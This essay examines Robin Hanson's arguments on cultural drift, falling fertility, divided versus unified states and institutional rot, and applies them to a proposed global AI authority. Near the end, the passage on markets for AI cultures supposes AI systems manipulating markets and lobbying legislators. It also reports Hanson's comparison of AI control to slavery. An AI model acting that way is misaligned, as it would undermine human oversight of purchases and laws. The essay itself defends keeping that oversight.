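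This happened because the villages differed, people copied the habits around them, and some habits did better than others. In *Cultural Selection*, Lewens (2024) describes the result as a pattern of descent with modification that resembles Darwin's. A custom can spread through births, conquest, migration or imitation, so selection doesn't require anyone to die. People also don't need to know what a custom is good for in order for it to spread. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in Conversations with Tyler's *Joseph Henrich on Cultural Evolution*, argues that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helped societies cooperate in larger groups, but people probably didn't believe in those gods for that reason.

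### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, an American scientist living in London, published an equation that splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait and w is fitness, the factor by which each member of the population multiplies in one round. A bar means an average and Δ means a change. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is positive if members with more of the trait tend to grow more, so the first term is the part due to selection. The second term, the part due to transmission, averages the changes inside each member and gives more weight to members that grow more.

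Suppose the members are four states of equal size and the trait is the quality of their courts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Good courts help a state grow, so its fitness is 1 plus half its trait value.

| State | Trait | Fitness | Share of the world after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.1 | 22% |
| B | 0.4 | 1.2 | 24% |
| C | 0.6 | 1.3 | 26% |
| D | 0.8 | 1.4 | 28% |

The average trait is 0.5 and the average fitness is 1.25. The variance of the trait, the average squared distance from 0.5, is 0.05. Since fitness rises by 0.5 for each unit of the trait, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, and dividing by 1.25 gives 0.02. Selection therefore raises the average trait from 0.5 to 0.52, only because states with better courts now make up more of the world. If internal drift also makes the courts in every state worse by 0.01 each round, the average still rises, but only to 0.51.

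If the four states merge into one with courts of average quality, there are no longer any differences between states, so the covariance is zero. The internal drift continues, and the average falls from 0.50 to 0.49. This happens even if the merged government is no worse than the old ones, because there is no better-run neighbour to outgrow it.

The equation is true by definition, but the example makes several assumptions that favour Hanson. The merged state could adopt state D's courts instead of the average, and would then start at 0.8 and take 30 rounds to drift down to 0.5. It might also notice that its courts were getting worse and repair them. The example also assumes that internal change is harmful on average, which is plausible for random changes to something that already works well, but less so for deliberate ones.

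Most importantly, the example leaves out selection inside the single state. Suppose the merged state lets its four provinces run their own courts, and people and money keep moving to the better-run provinces. The covariance across provinces is then the same as it was across states, and the average still rises by 0.01. A merger ends selection only on the traits it makes uniform, so a compute threshold would remove little of it.

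Having separate states doesn't guarantee improvement either, because selection reduces the differences between states that it depends on. If the four states never developed new differences, state D would gradually take over, and after about a dozen rounds selection would add less than drift took away. Drift can also outweigh selection from the start if the states are too similar. With only two states, at 0.4 and 0.6, selection adds 0.004 but the average still falls by 0.006.

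### Cultural drift

Hanson thinks something like this has already happened to the world. In *Our Big Oops* (2025) and his interview with Ivan, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he compares the conditions for cultural evolution three centuries ago with today's.

| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, of about 1,000 people each | One or two hundred national cultures, whose elites share a single world culture |
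| Selection | Frequent wars, famines and epidemics | Rich and peaceful cultures that hardly ever die |
| Change in the environment | World population doubled about every 1,000 years | World economy doubles in under 20 years |
| Change from within | Communities tried to keep their old ways | Activists and youth movements try to change them |

A peasant community that adopted a harmful marriage custom soon lost out to its neighbours, but a rich country that adopts one may not notice the harm for a century. Hanson thinks shared norms now drift at random and also revert towards human tendencies that cultural selection once restrained, such as laziness and a preference for the present over the future.

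Hanson thinks technology and business practices are improving at record rates, because one firm can try a new method alone and others can see whether it works. But some norms work only if nearly everyone follows them, or people punish anyone who breaks them. One of his examples is paid organ donation, which only Iran allows, so the rest of the world can learn only from Iran whether banning it is a mistake.

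Hanson supports this distinction with two comparisons. Coral reefs, rainforests and rivers are broken into small habitats with many small species, and he says more of today's life descends from species in such places than from species in large open ones. He also thinks industries dominated by a few firms innovate less, even though ideas spread more easily inside a big firm. He concludes that competition between species or firms matters more than improvement within them. When Ivan asked how large the biological effect was, Hanson called it substantial but gave no figure. The comparison with firms is also loose, because firms fail much more often than countries do and their founders can start again.

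In September 2026 Hanson wrote that the loss of variety and selection, together with a faster-changing environment, no longer seemed enough to explain how quickly cultures were getting worse. He now puts most of the blame on intellectuals and artists, who began to celebrate changes in morals and politics the way engineers celebrated new machines, but without the quick feedback engineers get. This weakens the link between cultural decline and world government, because if the main problem is reckless change, a cautious world government might do less damage than two hundred national governments that follow fashion.

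If elites everywhere already share one culture, a world government would also have less variety in deep norms left to destroy. The remaining variety is mainly in small, insular groups such as the Amish in North America and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews). A world government could leave them alone, as the United States mostly leaves the Amish alone, but they would have nowhere to go if it didn't. Hanson doesn't want to undo the merging of cultures by force. He says splitting the world into insular groups would be hard to enforce and would greatly reduce innovation.

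### Falling birth rates

Fertility is Hanson's main evidence. He also lists mental illness, drug addiction, overcomplicated law, and excessive spending on education and medicine, but only as plausible examples, without trying to measure how much drift contributes to them.

Women worldwide had 3.3 children on average around 1990 and 2.3 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024). The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate in *Terra Incognita* (2026) that the figure is now at most 2.19, slightly below the 2.20 needed to keep the world's population stable. The UN's figure for 2026 is 2.23, and the two economists accept that the gap is within measurement error, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, whereas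 the UN's central projection is a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084.

Fertility rates are falling in very different countries. In 2025 the rate was 0.87 children per woman in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.35 in Iran. Singapore's rate also reached 0.87, a record low for the country, and its government has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026 (Aris 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*).

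Roughly as Hanson would predict, a way of life that leaves fewer descendants has spread across countries with different religions, governments and incomes. But it might also have spread because city life, contraception and long schooling affect people similarly everywhere, whatever their norms. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick considered housing costs, childcare, women's education and several other explanations, and found that none accounts for the pattern. They suggest, in what they call speculation, that modern life makes it harder to raise a large family and easier to have no children. Some of the reasons are cultural, such as how much attention parents now think each child needs, and others are economic.

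Their statistics aren't clear evidence of a single world culture either. They separated a trend common to all countries from the trends particular to each, and found that the particular trends have become the main force pushing birth rates down. A single culture would be more likely to show up in the common trend. But 219 of the 236 countries and territories have a downward trend of their own, so a shared influence that reached them at different times could still be lowering birth rates.

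Hanson expects modern civilisation to be replaced because of low fertility. The Amish number about 400,000 and have doubled every 20 years for over a century, and he says they would dominate the world if they kept growing at that rate for another couple of centuries. His timeline is a little fast, since they would number about 410 million in 200 years and would need about 290 years to reach 9 billion. They would also have to keep their children in the community and keep having large families while they ran out of farmland and moved into other work.

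Hanson expects innovation to stop before then. In the growth models he relies on, ideas come from people, so a shrinking population produces fewer new ideas each year. If the number of researchers fell by 1 per cent a year forever, all future research would add up to only about 100 years of work at today's rate. In a follow-up essay, *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Ivan argues that this is the weakest part of Hanson's case. He notes that Charles Jones, the economist whose model Hanson cites, says his results are not a forecast. He also quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, who think universities and other specialised institutions have made progress less dependent on the number of people. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. But the economics can't settle this, because nobody has observed a rich world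 whose population shrank for a century. If AI did research, the supply of new ideas would also no longer depend on the size of the population.

### Divided Europe and unified China

The histories of Europe and China allow a large-scale comparison between many rival states and a single government. Nobody united Europe again after the fall of Rome, whereas China was under one government for much of the next 1,500 years, and modern economic growth began in Europe.

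The historian Eric Jones argued in *The European Miracle* (1981) that rivalry between states protected Europe from stagnation, because one ruler's mistake could not stop progress everywhere. Merchants, craftsmen and religious minorities could also take their skills to another country. The usual example is Columbus, who found a sponsor in Spain after Portugal turned him down. When the Ming court ended Zheng He's great naval expeditions in the 1430s, his captains had no other Chinese court to ask. Walter Scheidel argued more broadly in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that modern growth became possible because every attempt to rebuild a Europe-wide empire after Rome fell had failed, leaving room for competition among and within states.

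Selection among these states was also severe. The historian Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. In terms of the Price equation, selection in Europe was strong but was reducing the variety among states.

Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng make a more precise comparison in *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018). They model a continent whose rulers raise taxes to defend it against invaders, and whose armies protect nearby land better than distant land. A single empire can do well against one severe threat from one direction, such as China faced from the northern steppe, because it can put its capital near that frontier. When smaller threats come from several directions, as in Europe, one capital is too far from some of them, and several states survive.

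Their results favour division less than the other two accounts do. A single empire doesn't have to arm against its neighbours, so it can tax its people less, and its population grows faster in peacetime. European rulers taxed more heavily and spent more on their armies. But China was more exposed to occasional disasters, such as a successful invasion, that affected everyone at once. This suggests that a world government would cost less in normal times and be more dangerous when something went wrong. The model is about taxes and armies, though, so it doesn't show that unity made Chinese norms or institutions decay.

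Song China (960–1279) is the hardest case for anyone who thinks unity prevents innovation. It had movable type, gunpowder weapons, the magnetic compass and government paper money. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated that it produced about 125,000 tons of iron in 1078, an enormous amount for that century, though others dispute the figure. Supporters of the competition theory can point out that the Song had strong rivals to the north, the Liao and later the Jin, and paid them to keep the peace. But most of the inventing and trading went on inside one large state, where provinces, cities and merchants competed under a common government.

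Division isn't enough by itself either. India was also divided for much of its history and did not industrialise first. Industrialisation began in Britain, which had coal, colonies and, after 1707, one parliament and one market for England and Scotland. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that Europe benefited from having many states but one community of scholars, who wrote to each other across borders and tested each other's ideas. Europe's educated elite was therefore something of a monoculture during its most inventive centuries, which counts against Hanson's claim that a shared elite culture is the problem.

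The competition also did great harm. By the usual estimates, the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 killed 15 to 35 per cent of the people in the Holy Roman Empire. Europe's rivalries later led to colonial conquest and two world wars. Even if these rivalries eventually made Europe richer, the same kind of selection among states with nuclear weapons could kill most of the people it was supposed to benefit. So the comparison supports keeping several governments and the freedom to move between them, but gives little support to military rivalry.

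### Learning without collapse

Countries can copy each other's successes, so a better practice can spread without any country losing a war or collapsing. In 1990 New Zealand's central bank adopted a public target for inflation, and dozens of other countries have since done the same. The Price equation covers such cases if fitness includes the number of imitators. In Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen similarly suggested to Henrich that beliefs can spread without groups dying out. Henrich agreed but added that groups still compete.

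Hanson accepts that people copy, but he thinks they copy whoever has high status, and that the signs of status have drifted away from anything that helps a society last. Copying also works much better when results come quickly. People can judge an inflation target within a few years, but a new marriage norm may take generations to show its full effect.

Fertility doesn't fit this reply well, because governments count births every year and have known about the decline for decades. Singapore noticed the problem, spent heavily on it and still reached a record low. Nobody has found a remedy it is willing to use, so it has no success to copy. More countries trying different approaches would help, which supports Hanson's preference for variety, but those countries wouldn't have to be poor, at war or culturally isolated. They would need some freedom to differ and good records of the results, and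 deliberate trials of new norms could provide both.

When a global authority imposes the same rule on everyone, societies can no longer learn by comparing the results of different rules. If every country bans a method of training AI, no country can show what would have happened without the ban. That is a real loss if the worst outcome is a bad product, but if the worst outcome is a disaster that kills everyone, no one would be left to learn from it.

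### Markets for AI cultures

In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* (2026), Hanson became a little more hopeful about cultural drift. His hope depends on getting roughly human-level AI, or emulations of human brains, before our civilisation declines. He observes that most people strongly oppose letting markets run more of human life, but seem fairly comfortable letting them run the world of AI. Markets could then select among AI cultures strongly enough to end the drift.

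An AI culture here means the norms and habits that a group of AI systems shares and passes on. Suppose a thousand companies each run a large AI workforce, and these workforces differ in how freely they share information, how they settle disputes and how far ahead they plan. Companies would copy the workforces that earned the most and shut down those that lost money. There would again be variation, copying and selection, but without famine or war among people.

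Hanson had examined the conditions more closely in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* (2024). He argued that selection would be much stronger than it is among people today, because owners could copy digital minds faster than the economy grew, and competition would push their wages down to the cost of running them. Variety could rise or fall, since cheap communication would push digital minds towards one culture, but different groups might manage the change from humans to machines differently. He saw no reason to expect digital minds to be naturally less prone to drift. Their economy might also double every few months, which would give them less time to adapt. The case for optimism therefore rests mostly on stronger selection.

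He thinks people could prevent this if they love AIs so much that they give them rights that protect them from the market, or fear them so much that they pass laws forcing them to keep human values. Such laws would stop AI cultures from becoming more adaptive than ours. In the 2024 post, he compares strict control to slavery and argues that it would tie digital minds to a drifting human culture, so both would keep getting worse. He considers this a neglected downside of AI safety work.

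A global authority would make that drawback harder to escape, because no country could let AI cultures develop differently. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would delay the development of AI cultures everywhere. In 2024 Hanson estimated that the world had a little over half a century of progress left, at past rates, before a falling population stopped innovation. A halt of several decades could use up much of that.

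But a law could forbid AI systems to deceive their users, attack computers or resist being switched off, and leave companies free to vary everything else about how their systems work together. Human societies share laws against murder and fraud and still differ in many other ways. Hanson's objection applies to a law that made AIs copy all of human culture, but much less to a short list of shared limits.

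Hanson's solution also helps people only indirectly, since a successful AI economy could keep innovation going while human norms and birth rates continued to decline. He can call this a solution because he is willing to treat AI systems as descendants, but someone who isn't will see it as an AI civilisation replacing a failing human one.

### Adaptive for what?

A commenter on *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* complained that Hanson uses "adaptive" to mean several different things. The complaint is fair, because a society can succeed by one measure and fail by another.

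| What spreads | What counts as success | A success that fails by another measure |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | Surviving descendants | A couple has ten children, who all leave the parents' religion |
| A culture | People who keep up its practices, whether born into it or converted | City life attracts millions, who then have few children |
| An AI system | Copies that somebody pays to run | A profitable system makes its users lonelier |

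By the cultural measure, modern life has been the most adaptive way of life in history, since it has replaced almost every other. Hanson can answer that this can't continue. A culture with a low birth rate grows only as long as it can attract people from cultures with higher ones, and eventually there may be nobody left to convert except groups that have learned to resist. So the genetic and cultural measures may converge in the long run, although that could take centuries, and people might change their habits well before then.

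A company copies the AI system that earns money for it, and that system may do nothing to help a civilisation last. Investors also care little about the distant future. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, $100 due in a century is worth about 76 cents today. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* reports that Hanson blames the law for this, saying that courts stopped people from creating foundations that reinvest all their income forever. If such foundations were legal, they would grow until they had pushed interest rates down to the economy's growth rate. At 2 per cent, the same $100 would be worth nearly $14 today. Lower rates might make markets more patient, but they wouldn't make a company count the harm it does to people who are not its customers.

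Even a culture that lasts may not be worth having. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that if the Amish replaced modern liberal culture, selection would be working as it should. Hanson replied in the comments that people would lose things they value about their culture, just as Romans who liked their culture had reason to stop a Christian one from replacing it. He added that the fall of a culture this widespread would do damage almost everywhere. In *Our Big Oops* he argues that anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants needs those descendants to survive.

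That makes survival necessary for many other goals, which is a good reason to care about it, but it doesn't tell us how much of those goals to give up for it. Hanson says he values open intellectual inquiry most, and he expects the cultures now growing fastest to discard it. Stronger selection might eliminate it too. He therefore wants to combine a few things he cares about with whatever else helps a culture last. Selection can't choose those few things for him, so he needs deliberate steering almost as much as the supporters of a global authority do.

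Selection by markets has a further problem when the things being selected can change the market. Companies already do this through advertising and lobbying, but human needs limit how far they can go while their customers are people. AI systems may advise people on what to buy, write the advertisements and do much of the buying themselves. A group of AI systems could then prosper by getting other AI systems to prefer it, or by persuading legislators to change the rules, and its growth would be weak evidence that it served anyone else. In the example of the four states, this would be like letting each state decide how much its own courts counted towards its growth. People could prevent this by keeping the final say over purchases and laws. That is a form of control over AI, and Hanson would have to accept it for his markets to select anything that people have reason to want.

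## Why large governing bodies become rigid

Whoever has the final say over AI will have to keep changing the rules as the technology changes. Hanson fears that a global authority might gradually lose the ability to do this. The rot he describes in *Will World Government Rot?* is easiest to see in old software, which gets harder to change each year. Programmers eventually throw such software away and write something new, but a world government would have nobody outside it who could build a replacement.

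### How changes pile up

A governing body can become rigid through a series of sensible decisions, because each one can make the next change harder. Suppose an office requires a licence for training any large AI model. In its second year it exempts universities, so it has to define a university. Companies then start training models through university partners, and the office adds a rule about who owns the results. That rule relies on the definition, as do the contracts between companies and universities. To change the definition later, the office has to check the ownership rule and consider how the change would affect those contracts.

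In an invented example, each change to an office's rules takes 10 days of work, plus one day for every change so far, including itself, so the 100th takes 110 days. Writing new rules from scratch takes 5,000 days and resets the count to zero. The average work per change, including the rewrite, is lowest if the office rewrites the rules after √(2R/d) changes, where R is the number of days a rewrite takes and d is the number of days each change adds to each later one. Here that is √(2 × 5,000 / 1), or 100 changes.

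| Situation | Cost of a rewrite | Work each change adds to later ones | Best time to rewrite | Cost of the last change before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country's rules | 5,000 days | 1 day | After 100 changes | 110 days |
| Rules the whole world relies on | 45,000 days | 1 day | After 300 changes | 310 days |
| One country's rules, with few links between them | 5,000 days | ¼ day | After 200 changes | 60 days |

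Rewriting rules takes more work when every country and company has to adjust, so even a well-run global body would keep rigid rules for longer. Hanson asks whether keeping global governance simple and modular, with few dependencies between its parts, would be enough. Doing so helps a lot in this example.

The calculation also assumes that whoever decides on the rewrite suffers from the delays, but officials seldom do. In a competitive industry, a new firm can start from scratch without the old firm's permission, and customers who are tired of waiting can switch to it. People under a world government would have no other government to switch to, so they would have to persuade it to change.

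Research on software mostly supports this mechanism. Programmers call the extra work caused by past shortcuts "technical debt", a metaphor that Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. In the 1970s Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady studied successive releases of an IBM operating system. The number of modules grew steadily, but the number that each release affected grew much faster. Hanson also cites Clemente Izurieta and James Bieman (2013), who followed three open-source programs. They found that the original designs stayed intact, with no "rot", but that unrelated dependencies, which they called "grime", built up around the designs and made the programs harder to test and adapt.

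Old software doesn't always become hard to change, though. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, has grown from about 10,000 lines of code in 1991 to over 30 million, and thousands of programmers still change it every year. They keep much of the code in separate drivers, and anyone who dislikes the result can copy the code and start a rival version. The US tax service, which taxpayers can't swap for another, is closer to what Hanson fears. In the 2020s it was still processing individual tax returns on a system from the 1960s, after several failed attempts to replace it.

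### Groups that gather around the rules

Rules also become hard to change because somebody profits from them. The economist Mancur Olson explained how in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) and *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million people $3 a year and brings each of ten firms $20 million a year. The public loses $300 million a year and the firms gain $200 million, so the rule is wasteful. But each firm has good reason to hire lobbyists to defend it, while hardly anyone will write a letter to save $3.

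Olson argued that interest groups take a long time to organise and rarely disband, so a stable society accumulates them. They slow new technology that threatens their members, and their bargains make the law more complicated. He thought this helped explain why West Germany and Japan grew faster than Britain after 1945. Dictatorship, defeat and occupation had broken up many of their interest groups, while Britain's had survived.

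The comparison is suggestive but weak. West Germany and Japan were also rebuilding from ruins and copying technology that the United States already had. Switzerland and Sweden have been stable for much longer and are still rich. Olson's answer for Sweden was that its unions and employers' associations covered so much of the country that they would bear most of the losses from any waste they caused. Unlike a union of 1,000 printers, a federation of most workers in the country can't ignore the harm a bad rule does to the rest of the economy.

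A global authority's size would be a disadvantage. An interest group that made up a large share of one country would make up only a small share of the world, so it would bear less of the damage from the rules it wanted. The group would also gain more from a favourable rule, because the rule would apply in every market. AI has only a handful of leading developers, so they could organise easily. Inspectors and officials would form another interest group, since most of the staff of a body enforcing a halt would lose their jobs if the halt ended.

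### Whether old states and old firms decay

The best evidence that governments weaken with age comes from premodern states. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how the risk of death changes with age. They compiled the lifespans of 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800 and compared them with 291 political units from a separate database, as team member Luke Kemp explains in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). In both sets, the risk of ending rose for about 200 years and then levelled off. The rise remained when they excluded dynasties, which often end over a disputed succession.

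*Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023) notes that a person's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, so hardly anyone lives past 100, whereas a state's risk of collapse levels off, so a few states last for a very long time. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) quotes the paper's conclusion that new states have "some benefit of youth" that fades. Part of that benefit could come from gaps in the records. Historians are less likely to know about a state that fell after five years, and if such states are missing, young states will look safer than they were.

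The data also mix very different kinds of ending. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) explains that the dates reflect rough agreement among experts, and that an ending can be a general collapse, a coup or a change in the form of government, such as Rome's change from republic to empire. Rome was arguably an old state that replaced its institutions and carried on, which Hanson says old states find hard, but the change can be recorded as a death. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that publishes the dataset, also has a stricter version that counts only losses of independence lasting more than 25 years.

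Other studies have found that an empire's risk of collapse does not depend on its age. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found this in about 40 ancient empires, and Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, found it in 168 empires that lasted 298 years on average. If the risk is constant and the average lifespan is 298 years, an empire has about a 71 per cent chance of surviving another century, whether it is 10 years old or 500. Ciliberti points out that a good fit to this pattern doesn't prove that the risk is constant. His data treat Rome and Byzantium as one empire and each Chinese dynasty as a separate one, and other choices would change the ages. The study by Scheffer and colleagues probably deserves more weight because it is larger and covers more ordinary states, but it doesn't settle the disagreement.

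Even if states do age, dependencies between laws may not be the reason. Scheffer and colleagues suggest growing complexity as one possible cause, along with environmental damage, inequality and institutions that take wealth from the many for the few, but they did not test which was responsible. Kemp adds that the early farmers of Europe and the Pueblo societies of the American south-west recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks shortly before their populations collapsed. This slower recovery is closer to what Hanson means by rot than the date a state ended is. But the first farmers of Europe had no large governments, so a rigid central authority was not what weakened them.

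These studies are also hard to apply to a world government because they measure how long states lasted among rivals. Premodern states often ended when a neighbour conquered them. A world government would have no neighbours, so it could stay in power even if it were as weak as the states that fell. Its long survival would therefore be little evidence of how well it still worked.

Hanson accepts that the evidence from firms is less favourable to him, and cites *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015). The study followed 26,561 listed North American companies between 1950 and 2009 and found that age made little difference to their death rate. About half of any group of companies had disappeared after ten years. Companies that were larger at the start lasted longer, which also counts against the idea that size brings decay.

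Daepp and colleagues measure a company's age from when it first reports sales in the database, so a firm that had traded privately for 60 years could count as new. They also count mergers and acquisitions as deaths, and these made up 45 per cent of the total, while bankruptcy and liquidation made up only 8 per cent. *The End of the Corporate Life Cycle* (Loderer and Waelchli, 2013) avoided both problems by measuring age from incorporation and separating takeovers from failures. Among 10,219 listed US companies, older ones were less likely to fail or to be bought. A 25-year-old company's risk of disappearing was up to 35 per cent lower than a 5-year-old's. *Why Do Companies Fail?* (2016), from Australia's central bank, also found that older companies fail less often than younger ones with similar assets, debts and cash.

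Slower growth, which Hanson treats as the sign that individual firms rot, is a poor sign by itself, because a company that already sells to most of its possible customers has little room to grow. Loderer and Waelchli describe older listed companies as short of new opportunities but more focused and productive, which makes them look more like specialists than failing organisations.

Specialised organisations are vulnerable when their surroundings change. Loderer and Waelchli found that in distressed industries, a firm's risk of failure rose with age. This may be the most useful finding for AI. A global authority could spend 20 years becoming very good at inspecting large data centres, and look healthy throughout, but then face dangerous systems that people can train on scattered ordinary computers.

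### What happened to nuclear power

Hanson's example of overregulation is nuclear power, which has a long record of construction costs. The usual measure is the overnight cost, which is what a reactor would cost per kilowatt of capacity if it were built in one night and accrued no interest. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared these costs across several countries in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016). American reactors begun in the late 1960s often cost around $1,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. American reactors still under construction in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down, cost about $1,800 to $11,000 per kilowatt.

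Regulation contributed to this. American regulators kept adding requirements while plants were half built, so builders had to tear out finished work. Moving one pipe could require redesigning its supports and the cables beside it, so a late change added costs elsewhere in the plant, much as Hanson describes for software.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the increase regulation explains. In a 2020 study of American plants, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs other than standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. Some of that supervision existed to satisfy regulators, but some reflected poor management and low productivity on site. They also found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules were only part of the reason. High interest rates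 and weak demand for electricity worsened the delays of the 1970s and 1980s.

Other countries controlled costs better with similar technology. In France, construction costs about doubled, a much smaller increase than in America. The national auditor reported in 2012 that they had risen from €1,070 per kilowatt at Fessenheim, which opened in the late 1970s, to €2,060 at Chooz, which opened around 2000, both in 2010 euros. In South Korea, Lovering and colleagues found that costs fell by about half between the early 1970s and 2008.

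In a 2017 reply, Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler argued that overnight costs leave out the expense of delays and that the Korean figures came from the industry without an independent audit. In 2012 and 2013, South Korea discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts, and prosecutors charged about 100 people. Some of the savings may therefore have come from skipping safety checks.

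But only very large errors could make the Korean record look like the American one. Competition can't explain the difference either, because France and South Korea each relied on a dominant state-owned utility that built the same few designs repeatedly, while dozens of American utilities ordered plants that differed. Central planning may have kept costs down by giving builders practice. France lost that advantage when it stopped building for years. Its next reactor, Flamanville 3, joined the grid in 2024, 12 years late, and cost about four times the original estimate.

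International inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, but national regulators decide how reactors are built, so the nuclear record doesn't show that a single global regulator ruined an industry. The record better supports his case for variety, because people can estimate how much American regulation added to costs only if other countries, such as South Korea and France, have their own regulators for comparison.

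### When slow institutions direct fast ones

In June 2026 Hanson offered a broader explanation of why regulation becomes excessive. He thinks of society as many systems that change together, including firms, governments, cultures and political parties. Each can find and adopt better ways of surviving and spreading at its own speed. If all of them influenced each other equally, the fast ones would speed up the slow ones. Markets adapt faster than governments, but governments direct markets, and when markets try to direct governments, people often treat it as corruption and suppress it.

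Hanson traces this arrangement to war and law. Empires that could tax and draft their people without interference won more wars. Courts settled disputes better when the parties couldn't sway them. Rulers later merged local cultures into national ones to increase support for wars, and citizens who felt they belonged to one community began using the state to regulate each other's behaviour. On this account, excess regulation is a side effect of powers that grew for other reasons. Hanson thinks most specific regulations do worse than the private arrangements that would probably replace them.

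One reply is that a regulator who must restrain a firm can't let the firm decide. For decades, the American lead industry paid for much of the research on the safety of its own product, and drivers kept buying leaded petrol because it was cheap and worked well. The market adapted quickly to price and performance, but not to the harm lead caused. The average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 78 per cent between the late 1970s and 1991, as the government forced lead out of petrol and manufacturers stopped using it in food cans. Giving the industry as much influence as the regulator would probably have delayed this decline.

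Hanson's own account of courts supports the reply. If a legal system works better when the parties can't buy the verdict, the same should apply to a body that decides whether an AI model is too dangerous to release. A company that had spent billions on the model would gain a lot by changing the test. And because AI companies adapt faster than officials do, they would win most of the time if each side could influence the other equally.

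The Civil Aeronautics Board fits Hanson's theory better. It controlled American air fares and routes from 1938 and admitted no new major airline in four decades. Passengers had no easy way to overrule it, and the existing airlines were fairly comfortable. Businesses did influence government, but the influence came mainly from the firms that the rules protected, a pattern that Olson's theory covers and Hanson's leaves out. Letting markets influence regulators more freely could strengthen those same firms, since the newcomers who would benefit from change may not exist yet.

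A regulator can keep its decisions free of firms' influence and still learn from firms. It can publish the cost of each rule, let companies choose how to meet a limit, and compare results across places with different rules. When the United States capped sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1990, companies could not vote on the cap, but they could trade permits and find the cheapest way to cut emissions. The cuts cost less than most forecasters had expected. An AI authority could do something similar with a safety standard if it could measure safety nearly as well as sulphur, but nobody can do that yet.

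### How old institutions have reformed themselves

Hanson mentions one large legal clean-up, by the Roman emperor Justinian. By the sixth century, Roman judges faced centuries of imperial laws and the often contradictory writings of earlier lawyers. Justinian first had the laws collected and pruned, then in 530 assigned the jurist Tribonian to do the same with the lawyers' writings. Tribonian's commission finished in three years, and Justinian claimed that it had cut 3 million lines to 150,000. He banned lawyers from citing the old texts and from writing commentaries on the new compilation, since commentaries would have let the confusion return.

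Few governments could copy Justinian's simplification of Roman law. He could abolish the old law by decree, and his lawyers knew it well enough to decide what to keep. He could also protect the project. When rioters in Constantinople demanded the dismissal of its leader, Tribonian, in 532, Justinian removed him but continued the work and later reinstated him. Even so, Justinian began complicating the law again at once, issuing more than 150 further laws. The code had its greatest success much later and elsewhere, when medieval universities revived it and states across Europe adapted it.

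Most other examples involve outside pressure. Prussia reformed its army and administration after Napoleon defeated it in 1806. By 1868, Japan's leaders had seen what Western navies could do, and in the years that followed the country replaced its whole system of government. Tim Lenton, who worked on the study of premodern states, says in *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* that some societies came through crises and lasted much longer, but had to reinvent themselves. A world government could still have crises, but it would have no foreign government to learn from.

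Outside pressure can also come from peaceful comparison. The US Civil Aeronautics Board had no authority over airlines that flew only within California or only within Texas, and their fares were about half those on similar routes that it controlled. Economists and senators cited the difference in arguing against the board. Congress deregulated air travel in 1978, with the support of the board's own chairman, Alfred Kahn, and the board closed at the end of 1984. A rich and stable country abolished a 40-year-old regulator without a war, largely because a few places were outside the regulator's authority.

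International bodies have a mixed record of reforming themselves. Most governments say they want to change the UN Security Council, but it has had the same 15 seats since 1965 because any of the five permanent members can block an amendment. The Universal Postal Union, which has set the terms for international mail since 1874, did reform. American officials had complained for years that its rates made it too cheap to send small parcels from China. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave, and within a year the members agreed to let countries set more of their own rates.

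A global AI authority could copy some of these conditions. The small council that Scher and colleagues propose could rewrite its rules quickly, much as Justinian could, and expiry dates on those rules could force it to justify renewing them. The authority could also let some countries test different safety rules wherever a failure would stay local. The threat to leave is harder to copy, because a country that left a halt on AI could restart the race for everyone, while one that left the Universal Postal Union would have put only its own mail at risk. The authority would therefore have to make leaving difficult, which would weaken the pressure that has most often made old institutions change.

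## What a central authority would need to know

A global authority that is slow to change its rules could still govern AI well if it started with good ones. Whether it could know enough to write them is a new version of an old question. Since 1920, economists have argued about whether a government could know enough to run a whole economy without markets. In a history of that argument, Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) write that the collapse of communism in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe discredited central planning for over a generation. AI has reopened the question because it might be able to do the planner's work.

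### Planning without prices

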